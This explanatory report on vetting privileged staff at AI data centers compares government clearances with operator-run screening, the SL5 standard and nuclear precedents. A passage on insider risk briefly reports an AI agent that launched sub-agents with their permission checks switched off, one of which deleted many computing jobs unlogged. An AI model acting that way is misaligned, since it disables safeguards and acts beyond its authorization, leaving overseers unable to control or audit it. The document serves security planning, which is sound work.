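# Government clearances and operator-run vetting for privileged data-center staff

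## Who has privileged access at an AI data center, and two ways to vet them

An AI data center houses the specialized computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips. A few hundred people, working at such a site or remotely, have access to the hardware, networks, encryption keys or models. Fences and firewalls offer little protection if one of these people is a spy, holds a grudge or is careless, because that person is already inside them.

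Personnel vetting means checking people's backgrounds and deciding on the evidence whether to give them privileged access. There are two established ways to do this. A government can investigate and decide, as it does when it grants a security clearance for classified information. Or the company that runs the site can investigate and decide under government rules, as the operators of US nuclear power plants do. Neither system covers AI data centers in the United States unless they host classified work. No federal rule requires a clearance or even a background check for people with access to them, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

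### What there is to steal or break

Security analysts worry most about the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND, a US research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organization. Their size makes them harder to steal. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich note in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that a leading model's weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone. A thief has to get a very large file out of the building, over a network or on a disk.

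There is usually more than one copy of the model, though. During a long training run, the system saves checkpoints so that work can resume after a crash, and each checkpoint is a portable copy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists weak protection of checkpoints among the gaps in current standards. Training methods are even harder to guard. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, notes that a valuable algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. An employee can memorize those lines and get them past any exit control, so protecting such small secrets depends almost entirely on trusting the right people.

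An encryption key that unlocks the stored weights is about as valuable as the weights themselves. Accelerators, the specialized chips that do the computing, are expensive and breakable. Attacks through firmware, the low-level software built into servers, network cards and chips, are harder to notice. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and that malicious code there can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk. The draft gives special attention to the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server's motherboard that lets an administrator remotely restart the machine, control how it boots and update its firmware. Power and cooling take less skill to attack. The American Security Project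 notes that a cooling failure can shut down a hall and even destroy the hardware in it.

The jobs that reach these things are not all technical:

| Job | What the work reaches | What a hostile person in the job could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and key custodians | Stored weights, checkpoints, encryption keys | Copy the model, or hand over the key to someone who will |
| System and network administrators | Accounts, the management network, logs | Give others access, open a route out, erase the record |
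| Hardware technicians | Servers, accelerators, disks, firmware | Remove a disk, attach a device, load altered firmware |
| Facilities staff | Power, cooling, fire suppression | Halt the computing or damage the machines |
| Guards | Doors, badges, cameras | Let someone in, or look away |
| Cleaners and maintenance workers | The rooms themselves, often at quiet hours | Plant a device or carry something out |

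A job title is only a rough guide to access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what AI deployers can learn from personnel security, Martin and Mercer (2025) write that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gave them. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for the AI developer Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to its models. They could reach one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but did not get the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own document, describes the episode.

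Many of the people in the table do not work for the operator. Operators often keep a fairly small staff on site, according to *People risks for owners* (2023), guidance from NPSA, the British government's protective security agency. Customers send their own engineers, and contractors guard, clean and maintain the site. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* describes a contractor that serves 80% of the world's data center operators and supplies security personnel from the start of construction through daily operation. Sometimes the company that owns the weights is only a customer of the building. Its list of people with permission to use the weights will be much shorter than a list of everyone who can reach a machine while the weights are on it, and only the longer list will include the landlord's technicians.

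Vetting rules usually apply to people with either privileged access or unescorted access. Privileged access is physical or system access that lets a person copy, alter or disable what the site protects. Unescorted access is permission to enter a protected area without a vetted person alongside. An administrator working from another state can have privileged access without ever entering the building. A cleaner alone in the server hall has unescorted access and effectively has privileged access too. If the cleaner is escorted, the escort needs a deep check but the cleaner may not.

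### Insiders and the harm they do

An insider is a person whose authorized access could cause harm, whether or not the person knows it. NPSA defines the term more narrowly, as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. The broader definition suits a vetting rule better because the rule has to cover everyone with access before anyone exploits it, and because some people cause damage without intending to.

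Theft gets the most attention and has led to convictions, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Sabotage ranges from cutting the power to quietly corrupting a model in training. Carelessness can look much like sabotage from the outside, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case that a background check would not have helped predict. An employee gave an open-ended assignment to an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of computing jobs. No system was logging the employee's use of AI, and colleagues learned of the agents only from the deletion.

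Insiders who intend harm fall into several types. A planted insider takes the job in order to do damage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda drawn up with experts from industry and government, cites North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get US technology jobs. A recruited or coerced insider was honest when hired but later gave in to money, blackmail or a foreign intelligence service. A disaffected insider acts out of grievance or conviction, often alone.

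Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became threats after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This is a strong argument against vetting people only at hiring. However, the finding may somewhat understate infiltration, because it covers only insiders who were caught, and a trained agent with a good cover story is presumably the hardest to catch. Evidence in this field is generally thin, and Martin and Mercer write that personnel security relies on custom and established process, much of it with little empirical support.

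A check at hiring can still help prevent later recruitment by an intelligence service if it turns up debts or foreign ties that the service could exploit. Gekker and colleagues argue for deeper checks than ordinary employers run, in large part for this reason.

### Who investigates and who decides

In operator-run vetting, the company that runs the site collects the evidence and decides on access, usually under government rules. This differs from a government clearance in four ways.

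| Question | Government clearance | Operator-run vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence? | Government investigators or their contractors, starting from a long form that the applicant fills in | The company, often through a commercial screening firm |
| Which records may they see? | Criminal, financial and employment records, foreign contacts and travel, and the government's own security files | What the law opens to a private employer, plus any government records that the program's rules add |
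| Who decides? | A government official | The company, against criteria that a regulator sets |
| Who answers for a mistake? | The government agency | The company: to its regulator for admitting the wrong person, and to the applicant, under employment law, for an unlawful refusal |

The government's advantage is mostly its access to records. Gekker and colleagues write that clearance investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, substance use, mental health treatment and social media, and that the process can include a polygraph. A false answer can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. A private employer can ask about some of this, but it has no right to read intelligence files, so it cannot check an applicant's foreign contacts against them. The employer does, however, know what the job involves, and its supervisors see the person every working day.

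Who bears the consequences of a mistake probably affects vetting decisions too. Rejecting a good engineer has little effect on a government official, but it can immediately leave a site manager with an empty shift, and NPSA warns of pressure to overlook screening when a site needs contractors quickly. Officials will therefore probably lean toward refusal and companies toward admission, at least where no regulator inspects the company's decisions.

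Few real programs are run entirely by the government or entirely by the operator. Nuclear operators decide on access themselves, but they get FBI criminal records through their regulator. At US airports, the federal government checks applicants against its watch lists and the airport issues the badge. A contractor's employee can get a government clearance only if the employer holds a facility clearance and sponsors the person. For AI companies, Gekker and colleagues describe two possibilities. The government could extend ordinary clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or a tailored investigation could borrow parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. A rule writer therefore has four choices to make and can, for instance, have the government check records and let the operator decide on access.

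### What vetting leaves to other safeguards

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies that report to regulators, sorts the evidence on insider risk into means, motive and opportunity, with vetting falling under motive. According to the guide, even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

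The other safeguards mainly limit the opportunity for misuse. Under a two-person rule, nobody can take a sensitive step such as copying weights until a second authorized person approves it, so one bad hire cannot do it alone. The rule still depends on vetting, because it fails if both people are compromised or if the second approves whatever the first submits. Logging discourages misuse and gives investigators a record to work from. In the case of the deleted jobs, Anthropic believed that the agent had meant to remove only its own but could not confirm this because no record existed. Administrators can often alter or switch off the logs, which is a reason to vet these staff more closely than their rank would suggest.

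Having fewer people to vet also helps. Gekker and colleagues urge companies to apply "need-to-know" strictly, so that even a cleared person sees only what the job requires. Hardware can shorten the list further. With confidential computing, as Guo and Tomlinson describe it, data stays encrypted while the chip processes it, so even the site's operators can't read it. If that protection works, a technician may no longer be able to steal the weights but can still wreck the server.

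*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten of the company's controls, including two-party approval for access to weights, caps on outgoing bandwidth and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, and that no leading AI developer is currently secure against them.

### Present practice, and what the standards leave out

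Gekker and colleagues find that an ordinary commercial background check typically covers little beyond criminal records and past employment. It will not reveal that an applicant is deep in debt or in touch with a foreign intelligence service.

Security certifications do not add much depth to the screening. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, normally requires a company to screen candidates in proportion to the risk, but the company judges what is proportionate. In a SOC 2 report, which American business customers often request from cloud providers, an auditor tests a company's own controls against general criteria. Both documents can assure a customer that some screening takes place, but they do not set how far back it must go or which records it must cover. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving commercial cloud services, includes physical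 security requirements meant to deter insiders, but these apply only to systems that serve federal agencies, as the American Security Project explains.

Recent studies of AI data center security say little about personnel. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several from NIST, and found that none had been designed for AI training. Its threat model includes "sophisticated insider threats", but the six key gaps it identifies concern network traffic, management systems, hardware and firmware supply, checkpoints, attack detection, and physical security and emissions. IAPS consulted 21 experts, found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers, and called for one. Its other recommendations are to fund research, share incident reports, and move supply chains out of China.

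The NIST draft of July 2026, by Guo and Tomlinson, comes closest. It calls insider threats a critical risk and names employees, contractors and administrators who might steal, sabotage or unintentionally expose models. But it excludes personnel from its scope, along with the site perimeter, power and cooling, and the supply chain, and leaves all of these to a separate initiative. Its remedies are technical: continuous authentication, monitoring, and human approval for critical actions. NIST has also put personnel security on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centers.

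This seems to reflect a division of labor among computer-security specialists rather than a judgment that vetting is useless. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked adapted government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness, though not among their ten most important priorities, and work on SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, does divide staff into tiers. For now, each operator and its customers decide how deeply to vet staff. RAND researchers who studied US security compliance regimes question whether voluntary commitments are adequate when companies compete and their practices differ. No standard for AI data centers offers a ready-made vetting condition, so a regulator who wants one today has to borrow from industries that already vet their staff.

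## Deciding which jobs need vetting, and how deep

Before vetting data-center staff, someone has to decide which jobs require it and how much each investigation should cover. These decisions depend on the job rather than the person who holds it. The U.S. Army tells its security managers that a position's sensitivity comes from its duties, and that a job can be sensitive even if it involves no access to classified information.

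An operator can grade a job in four steps:

1. List everything the job can reach, both in the building and over the network.
2. Rate the worst damage that one person in the job could do alone.
3. Ask whether an escort, a second person or a technical limit reduces that damage, and lower the rating if it does.
4. Set the depth of the investigation to match the remaining risk.

Step 3 requires the most judgment. A technician who works alone in a server hall may need a deep investigation, while one who always works beside a vetted colleague may not. If the second technician is ever left alone, the lower grade of vetting is no longer appropriate.

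### The federal model

The US government grades its own jobs in much this way and calls the process position designation. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued in 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), require agencies to designate every position and record the result. The method also covers contractors' jobs. According to the Department of Commerce's *Position Sensitivity*, the hiring manager fills in an online questionnaire and the human resources office then validates it. This check is useful because the manager, who knows the work best, also wants the post filled.

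The official first considers how much a person in the job could damage national security. The regulation in force, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal rules), has three levels. A person in a noncritical-sensitive job could cause significant or serious damage, one in a critical-sensitive job "exceptionally grave" damage, and one in a special-sensitive job "inestimable" damage. OPM's *Position Designation Tool* defines "inestimable" as too severe to compute or measure.

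Those adjectives offer little guidance for grading a job, but the regulation's examples are more helpful. A job is critical-sensitive if it carries major responsibility for operating or maintaining critical infrastructure, together with "the ability to act independently without detection to compromise or exploit" it. Unlimited control over who enters an area holding Top Secret material also makes a job critical-sensitive, so the grade of a guard's job depends on what the guarded area contains.

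Officials also rate jobs as low, moderate or high risk to public trust, and a critical-sensitive or special-sensitive job is automatically high risk. In an early version of the full scoring chart, *Position Designation of National Security and Public Trust Positions* (2010), the official rates each kind of duty separately. A severe rating adds 50 points, a moderate one 15 and a limited one 1. A final score of 50 or more makes the job high risk, and 16 to 49 makes it moderate. Major responsibility for running computer systems scores 50, while similar work under a superior's technical review scores 15. A person who vets identities for badges scores 50, and an unarmed guard with no control over restricted areas scores 1. OPM and ODNI have since revised the system, most notably in 2022, but it still has four steps and still takes supervision into account.

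The official then adjusts the total for supervision. An administrator with one severe duty, whose program affects the whole government, starts at 50 points and stays there with little or no supervision, which is high risk. Close technical supervision takes off 15 points, and the resulting 35 is moderate. If the administrator also issues badges, the total starts at 100, and no amount of supervision brings it under 50. OPM counts supervision as close only if a technical expert continually reviews all of the work.

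The 2010 chart can count the same safeguard twice, a flaw that an operator should avoid copying. It automatically rates an engineer who could sabotage critical infrastructure undetected as high risk. If supervision effectively controls that danger, the rating drops to severe, at 50 points, and the supervision adjustment can then subtract up to 15 more. It is safer to record each safeguard once, beside the damage it limits.

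The final designation determines the level of investigation. OPM's *Position Designation Overview* (2023), a training session for agencies, paired low-risk jobs with a Tier 1 investigation, moderate-risk jobs with Tiers 2 and 3, and high-risk jobs with Tiers 4 and 5. In one practice case, a mail clerk had regular access to personal information, even though the job title sounds harmless.

### An invented site with 600 badge holders

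Suppose a company trains and runs a leading model at a single site, and the model's weights sit in readable form in the machines' memory while they work. The site is invented, and so are its numbers. It has 600 badge holders:

- 20 custodians of weights or keys
- 80 administrators and security staff, some of whom usually work from another state
- 200 hardware technicians
- 300 facilities staff, guards and cleaners

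Contractors employ 150 of the 600, and 60 are foreign nationals. Neither fact changes a job's grade, but either can make the person in it harder to investigate.

The last group is too varied for a single grade. Suppose 40 of the 300 are either guards who control the doors of the server halls or engineers who can shut off power and cooling with nobody watching, and the other 260 enter the halls only with an escort. "Basic" vetting here means checking identity, work history and criminal record. "Deep" vetting adds interviews and checks on finances and foreign ties.

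| Group | People | What limits the damage one person can do | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and key custodians | 20 | A second person must approve each copy | Deep |
| Administrators and security staff | 80 | Very little, since they run the controls | Deep |
| Hardware technicians | 200 | Nothing, when they work alone | Deep |
| Door guards, power and cooling engineers | 40 | Very little, especially at night | Deep |
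| Other facilities staff, guards and cleaners | 260 | An escort in the halls | Basic |

The result is 340 deep investigations, mostly of technicians, covering more than half the site's staff. The custodians keep the top grade because the two-person rule itself depends on vetting. Supervisors need at least the same grade as the people they supervise, as in the 2010 federal chart.

### The five levels of the SL5 Standard

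*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, is written for AI companies that face the most capable state attackers. It assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the model weights at level 5. The company reviews each position's level every year and whenever the duties or access change significantly.

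Everyone, even at level 1, fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long form for a federal clearance. The company can check the answers only against records open to a private employer.

| Level | Screening | Duties the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Private SF-86; level 1 repeats screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| 3 | Private SF-86 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
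| 4 | Private SF-86 plus verified interviews with the person and references | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges the two-person approval rule |
| 5 | As level 4, repeated every 13 months | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

Staff in jobs at higher levels are rescreened more often. Moving to a job at a higher level also triggers a new screening, as does a warning sign from monitoring.

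The strictest rules apply to Red Zones, the hardened areas that must contain every system with a network path to protected models or secrets. On the invented site, every server hall would be a Red Zone. Only people at level 5 may enter one unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including people at level 4 and vendors, needs continuous escort by someone at level 5, and the site must log everything they do. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a level 5 custodian.

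These rules are hard to apply if only a small group of custodians holds level 5. If the invented site kept level 5 for its 20 custodians and ran four crews around the clock, five custodians would be on duty at a time, enough for two pairs. Those pairs would have to escort about 50 technicians, as well as any cleaners, so repairs would nearly stop. In practice, the site would have to raise many technicians to level 5, even though their job doesn't involve managing the weights.

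Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions of the levels, the passing criteria and the difficult cases to a separate document, the *Sensitivity Levels Framework* of November 2025. A rule that adopts the standard therefore needs to also address the framework or supply its own definitions.

The task force later updated the standard on June 4, 2026 but still calls it version 0.1, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Under the revised screening control, SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a company can either enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides, or run the five levels itself. The control no longer mentions the Private SF-86, and it describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research. The task force considers the government path stronger and leaves open whether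 private vetting can be enough against a state. SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, from the same update, keeps the five levels, the interviews and the rule on entering Red Zones. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research training program, lists a further iteration of the standard among the team's projects. Because two different texts are numbered 0.1, any rule that cites the standard should also give the date of the version it cites.

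### How escorts and hardware change the count

Official rules on escorts are strict. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires anyone escorting a visitor into a Top Secret area to be on the list of people who may enter it alone. The US Department of Energy (2024) tells escorts at its headquarters to keep visitors in sight at all times and accompany them even to the restroom.

Escorting works fairly well for a cleaner, because a watcher can see whether someone is emptying a bin or plugging a device into a server. Technicians are harder to supervise because they have a good reason to plug devices into servers. A guard probably couldn't tell a routine firmware update from a malicious one, and a guard's presence would not count as close technical supervision under OPM's definition, so a technician's escort should be another technician.

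The site could therefore vet half of its 200 technicians deeply and have them escort the other half, which would cut the number of people who need deep vetting from 340 to 240. If technicians work in teams of four, with two at level 5 and two under escort, this would also satisfy the SL5 rule that two authorized people be present. Work would be slower, because technicians get less done while watching a colleague. Hiring 100 separate escorts would not reduce the number of deeply vetted people further, because the escorts would need deep vetting too, and it would raise the number of badge holders from 600 to 700.

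Better hardware could shrink the group that needs deep vetting. Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators with a strong form of confidential computing, in which only the chip can decrypt the weights and it runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Technicians would still need more than a basic check, because they could wreck the machines, but the full inquiry into foreign ties would be harder to justify. Without them, the deep group would shrink to 140. The 80 administrators would stay in it because they control which code may run on the machines. The 40 guards and engineers would also stay, since any one of them could still bring down a whole hall or let a saboteur into it.

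Operators should not yet lower the technicians' grade on this ground. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a secure area in the server's main processor rather than being controlled by the accelerator itself. Makers of commercial chips also exclude physical attacks, including those by a hostile technician, from the threats they design against. In software, an attacker may be able to combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single one of them would reveal. Closing such gaps takes years because manufacturers have to build the protections into the chip's design.

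The table compares the options, applying the 13-month interval for level 5 to everyone in the deep group. The workload figures are calculated from that interval, not measured in a working program.

| Arrangement | People who need deep vetting | Deep rescreenings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the top grade | 600 | 554 |
| Jobs graded, technicians work unescorted | 340 | 314 |
| Half the technicians escort the other half | 240 | 222 |
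| Hardware never exposes readable weights | 140 | 129 |

### Grading too many people high, and missing others

If the site put all 600 people in the deep group, a team of investigators who can do 314 deep rescreenings a year would fall behind by 240 files every year. Rescreening all 600 at level 1 would still produce 400 files a year, but none of them would need interviews, which take far more of an investigator's time than a records check. Putting everyone in the deep group looks cautious because no manager then has to explain why a person who turned out to be a spy got only a basic check.

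A backlog weakens security. Investigators under pressure will cut interviews short, and the custodian's file will wait in the same queue as the gardener's. New staff will also spend longer on provisional access, which the SL5 Standard allows during vetting only with extra safeguards. If those safeguards include an escort, vetted staff will lose working hours to escorting.

The opposite mistake usually comes from grading by job title. A manager who thinks of AI security as a computing problem might list only the 100 custodians, administrators and security staff, leaving out all the technicians and the 40 people who control the doors, power and cooling. Under the 2010 federal chart, a guard company employee who vets identities for badges could score 50 points, while a colleague at the same company with no control over a restricted area could score 1.

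Remote administrators are also easy to miss, because an operator who starts from the badge system may never see them. All the administrators on the invented site hold badges, but a real operator has to compare the badge list with the list of privileged accounts. The SL5 Standard would require a remote administrator to work from inside a Red Zone, which could be at a remote office but not at home.

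Cleaners tend to end up with more access than their grade allows. The 260 people in the basic group have that grade only because somebody escorts them in the halls. If the night shift is short-handed and the escort leaves to deal with a cooling alarm, a cleaner with a basic check is alone with the weights. An inspector can catch this by comparing the escort logs with the door records, if the operator wrote down which grades depend on an escort. Access also tends to grow during a career, as Martin and Mercer observed of insiders, so a grade that was right at hiring may be too low two years later. An annual review should therefore check what each person's badge and accounts open before looking at the job description.

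## Using government clearances: who can get one and how long it takes

A Top Secret clearance would be the most thorough check available for the 340 people at the hypothetical site who need deep vetting, because it draws on the government's intelligence files. But people can't apply for a clearance themselves. An employer has to sponsor them, and most data-center operators can't do that.

### Sponsoring the company, then the employee

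A company first needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that it may do classified work. 32 CFR part 117, which contractors call the NISPOM, governs these clearances. A company cannot apply for itself. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, must sponsor it and show that it needs classified information for a contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of what the administration now calls the Department of War, then examines most such companies. The company must be organized under US law, and its senior manager and the officials in charge of security and insider threats need clearances themselves.

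DCSA also reviews the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company discloses its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and contracts on Form SF 328. If a foreign interest has too much power over the company, the company must agree to limits on that power. A board resolution may be enough for a small stake, but a foreign owner with control may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

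A data-center company with foreign investors, customers and suppliers could need a long time to fill in that form. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on industrial security, contractors complained that one broad question, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal coordination. DCSA aims to finish 90% of facility-clearance and ownership reviews within 14 days of receiving the package and the rest within 30, but those targets don't include the months of preparation. Putting limits on a foreign owner should take another 45 days on average. DCSA then carries out inspections. It completed over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and documented over 800 violations, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

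Once the company has its facility clearance, it can sponsor employees whose work requires access to classified information, but not everyone it would like to vet. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide by Jones from a recruitment site for cleared workers, quotes the rule that limits requests to "the minimum number of employees and consultants necessary for operational efficiency". The rule also forbids companies to build up a "cache of cleared employees".

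This shuts out an operator whose customers are all private. Model weights may be worth billions, but they are a trade secret, not classified information, so no agency has grounds to sponsor the company. Even if one hall of the invented site ran a classified system for the military, the operator could sponsor only the technicians who work on that system, not the ones who look after the commercial model next door.

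An operator without classified work may be able to get some staff cleared in two ways. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors some people at critical-infrastructure companies, but it does so to let them read classified threat warnings, not to vet a workforce. A pilot program described at the NISPPAC meeting lets small defense contractors rent classified computing from a provider instead of building their own secure rooms. A data-center operator that became such a provider would have classified work, and therefore a sponsor. For everyone else, the government would need a new legal basis to investigate them.

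### Clearances for access to nuclear material

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Under 10 CFR part 11, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires government approval for people with access to certain nuclear material, even if they never see classified information. The rule applies to licensees that hold enough material to raise concerns about a weapon, such as five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or two kilograms of plutonium. It does not cover ordinary power plants because their fuel is not enriched enough.

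The licensee starts by listing jobs. A job requires an authorization called NRC-U if the person in it could steal the material, or commit sabotage that endangers the public, by acting alone, working with a colleague who has a lesser authorization, or ordering or coercing somebody else. Every member of the guard force needs NRC-U too. Other people who enter the protected area unescorted need the lesser NRC-R. The investigation for NRC-U is about as deep as the one for a Top Secret clearance, and the one for NRC-R is comparable to that for Secret. The licensee pays for the investigation, and the NRC decides whether to grant the authorization.

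This is very close to what an AI rule would need. If the rule protected model weights instead of plutonium, the first test would cover the 340 people in the invented site's deep group. The 260 who enter the halls only under escort would need neither authorization.

However, the precedent is narrow. The NRC's power comes from the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before any agency could do the same for model weights. Only a handful of plants hold so much material, and they make fuel for the Navy, so many of their workers would need clearances anyway. Applicants under an AI version would also join the same queue as everyone else. In some months of 2025, the fastest 90% of the NRC's own initial Top Secret cases took more than 200 days on average, according to slides from the NISPPAC meeting.

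### From the questionnaire to the decision

The applicant fills in the SF-86, which asks for ten years of homes and jobs, and generally seven years of foreign contacts, foreign travel, drug use and money trouble. A deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that people typically take three to ten days to complete the application, and another two to five if they have to correct it. DCSA finds errors in 5% of applications, while the US Agency for International Development found them in 50%. A simpler form is gradually replacing the SF-86.

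The answers people give during vetting are themselves worth stealing. Czyz (2026), testifying to Congress for GAO in *Personnel Vetting*, said that two cyber incidents in 2015 exposed sensitive data, including vetting files, on over 22 million federal employees and contractors. A file listing the debts and relatives abroad of everyone with access to a leading AI model would help a foreign recruiter choose whom to approach.

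Investigators then check the answers. DCSA does about 95% of the government's background investigations. For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly check records, such as criminal and credit files, and interview people if something needs explaining. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant, references, coworkers and neighbors. Some of this work is getting faster. In June 2026, DCSA said that AI was cutting background-check work from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software makes many small decisions and passes the results to a human. But in the quarter ending that June, the average Top Secret investigation still took 82 days.

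In the last step, adjudication, an official reads the file and decides. The official applies the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement and substance misuse
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
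- handling protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline describes what raises concern and what can ease it. For example, a large unpaid debt counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off. The official has to weigh the whole person and resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. At an AI company, foreign influence would probably cause the most difficulty, since many engineers have close family abroad. Under that guideline, the official considers which country the relatives live in, what ties they have to its government and whether anyone could use them to put pressure on the applicant.

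The director of the office that handles contractors' contested cases told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. Employers rarely sponsor a person they expect to fail, and some people with something to hide presumably never apply. The process therefore filters out more people than the 98% figure suggests, although nobody seems to know how many more.

### Starting early, and changing employers

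A contractor's employee can sometimes start before the final decision, on a temporary eligibility usually called an interim clearance. Jones explains that the government may grant one only if nothing adverse has turned up, and normally for no more than a year. People who are not US citizens cannot get an interim or full clearance, only a limited form of access. If something adverse emerges later, the government can withdraw the interim clearance, and the employee cannot appeal.

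A person who already holds a clearance can usually take it to a new employer that has a facility clearance. Agencies must generally accept one another's decisions, as GAO noted in a 2024 review. Within the Department of War, transfers took an average of one day for years, and up to two days in the spring of 2026. No comparable figure covers the whole government.

However, transfers can stall if continuous vetting (automated record checks on people who already have access) has raised an alert that is still unresolved. Contractors want to know how long these alerts take to resolve, and DCSA is collecting more data on them, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026).

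### The backlog shrank, then grew again

DCSA had about 291,000 pending investigations in September 2024, by the count in use at the time. That number fell to about 117,000 by the end of 2025, according to that period's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. The council has since lowered its older figures without explanation. Its current chart shows 259,000 cases for September 2024 and 109,000 for December 2025, a somewhat smaller drop.

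The number of cases fell to a low of 98,000 in January 2026. DCSA hoped to reach about 80,000 by the end of September, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for January to March. But the number rose in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June).

Two official documents from the Performance Accountability Council disagree about how far it rose. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that quarter gives 121,000 cases and calls the increase "concerning". Its companion volume, the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, gives over 152,000. The companion volume attributes the increase to new requests from the military and other agencies, and to a rise from 9,000 to 27,000 in investigations that follow up continuous-vetting alerts. Those 27,000 cases would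 account for most of the gap if they are counted only in the higher figure, but neither document says so.

For contractors' employees, part of the queue had moved from investigation to adjudication. DCSA's slides for NISPPAC show that their pending investigations fell from 35,000 in late 2024 to 13,500 in February 2026, while finished investigations waiting for an adjudicator rose from 2,000 to about 12,000. An official explained that clearing the investigation backlog had sent many files to the adjudicators at once.

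Czyz testified in February 2026 that agencies had not met the government's goals for the investigation stage since 2021. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took 206 days on average, against a goal of 114. Jones notes that Congress repealed the 60-day legal standard in 2023 and that its replacement does not specify a number of days.

A late computer system is part of the trouble. The Department of Defense began work on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It now expects to finish by the end of fiscal 2027. The $4.6 billion that press accounts and officials often give as its cost also covers the old systems. According to Czyz, $2.4 billion was spent through fiscal 2024, including about $1.3 billion to keep the old systems running, and another $2.2 billion is projected through 2031. GAO found the new cost estimate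 reliable but not the schedule, because the program has not identified which tasks would delay the finish if they slipped. Since April 2025, the council has postponed at least 46% of the reform milestones that depend on NBIS.

### Why the published waiting times disagree

Official-looking figures for clearance times range from 44 to 243 days. In September 2026, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported DCSA's latest averages for contractors' employees. Top Secret cases took 97 days to investigate and 126 to adjudicate, while Secret cases took 59 and 117. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for January to March 2026, as quoted by Jones, gives much lower figures of 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret. These cover only the investigation and exclude the slowest 10% of cases.

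Even so, 57 days is a long way from 97. The council's later reports make it possible to trace the difference:

| What the figure covers | Top Secret, days | Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, fastest 90%, January to March 2026, as first published | 57 | 44 |
| The same, as the council restated it a quarter later | 90 | 51 |
| The same quarter, counting every case | 108 | 61 |
| The next quarter, counting every case | 82 | 57 |
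| Contractors' employees only, counting every case | 97 | 59 |
| Adding adjudication | 223 | 176 |
| Adding initiation, the paperwork before the investigation | 243 | 197 |

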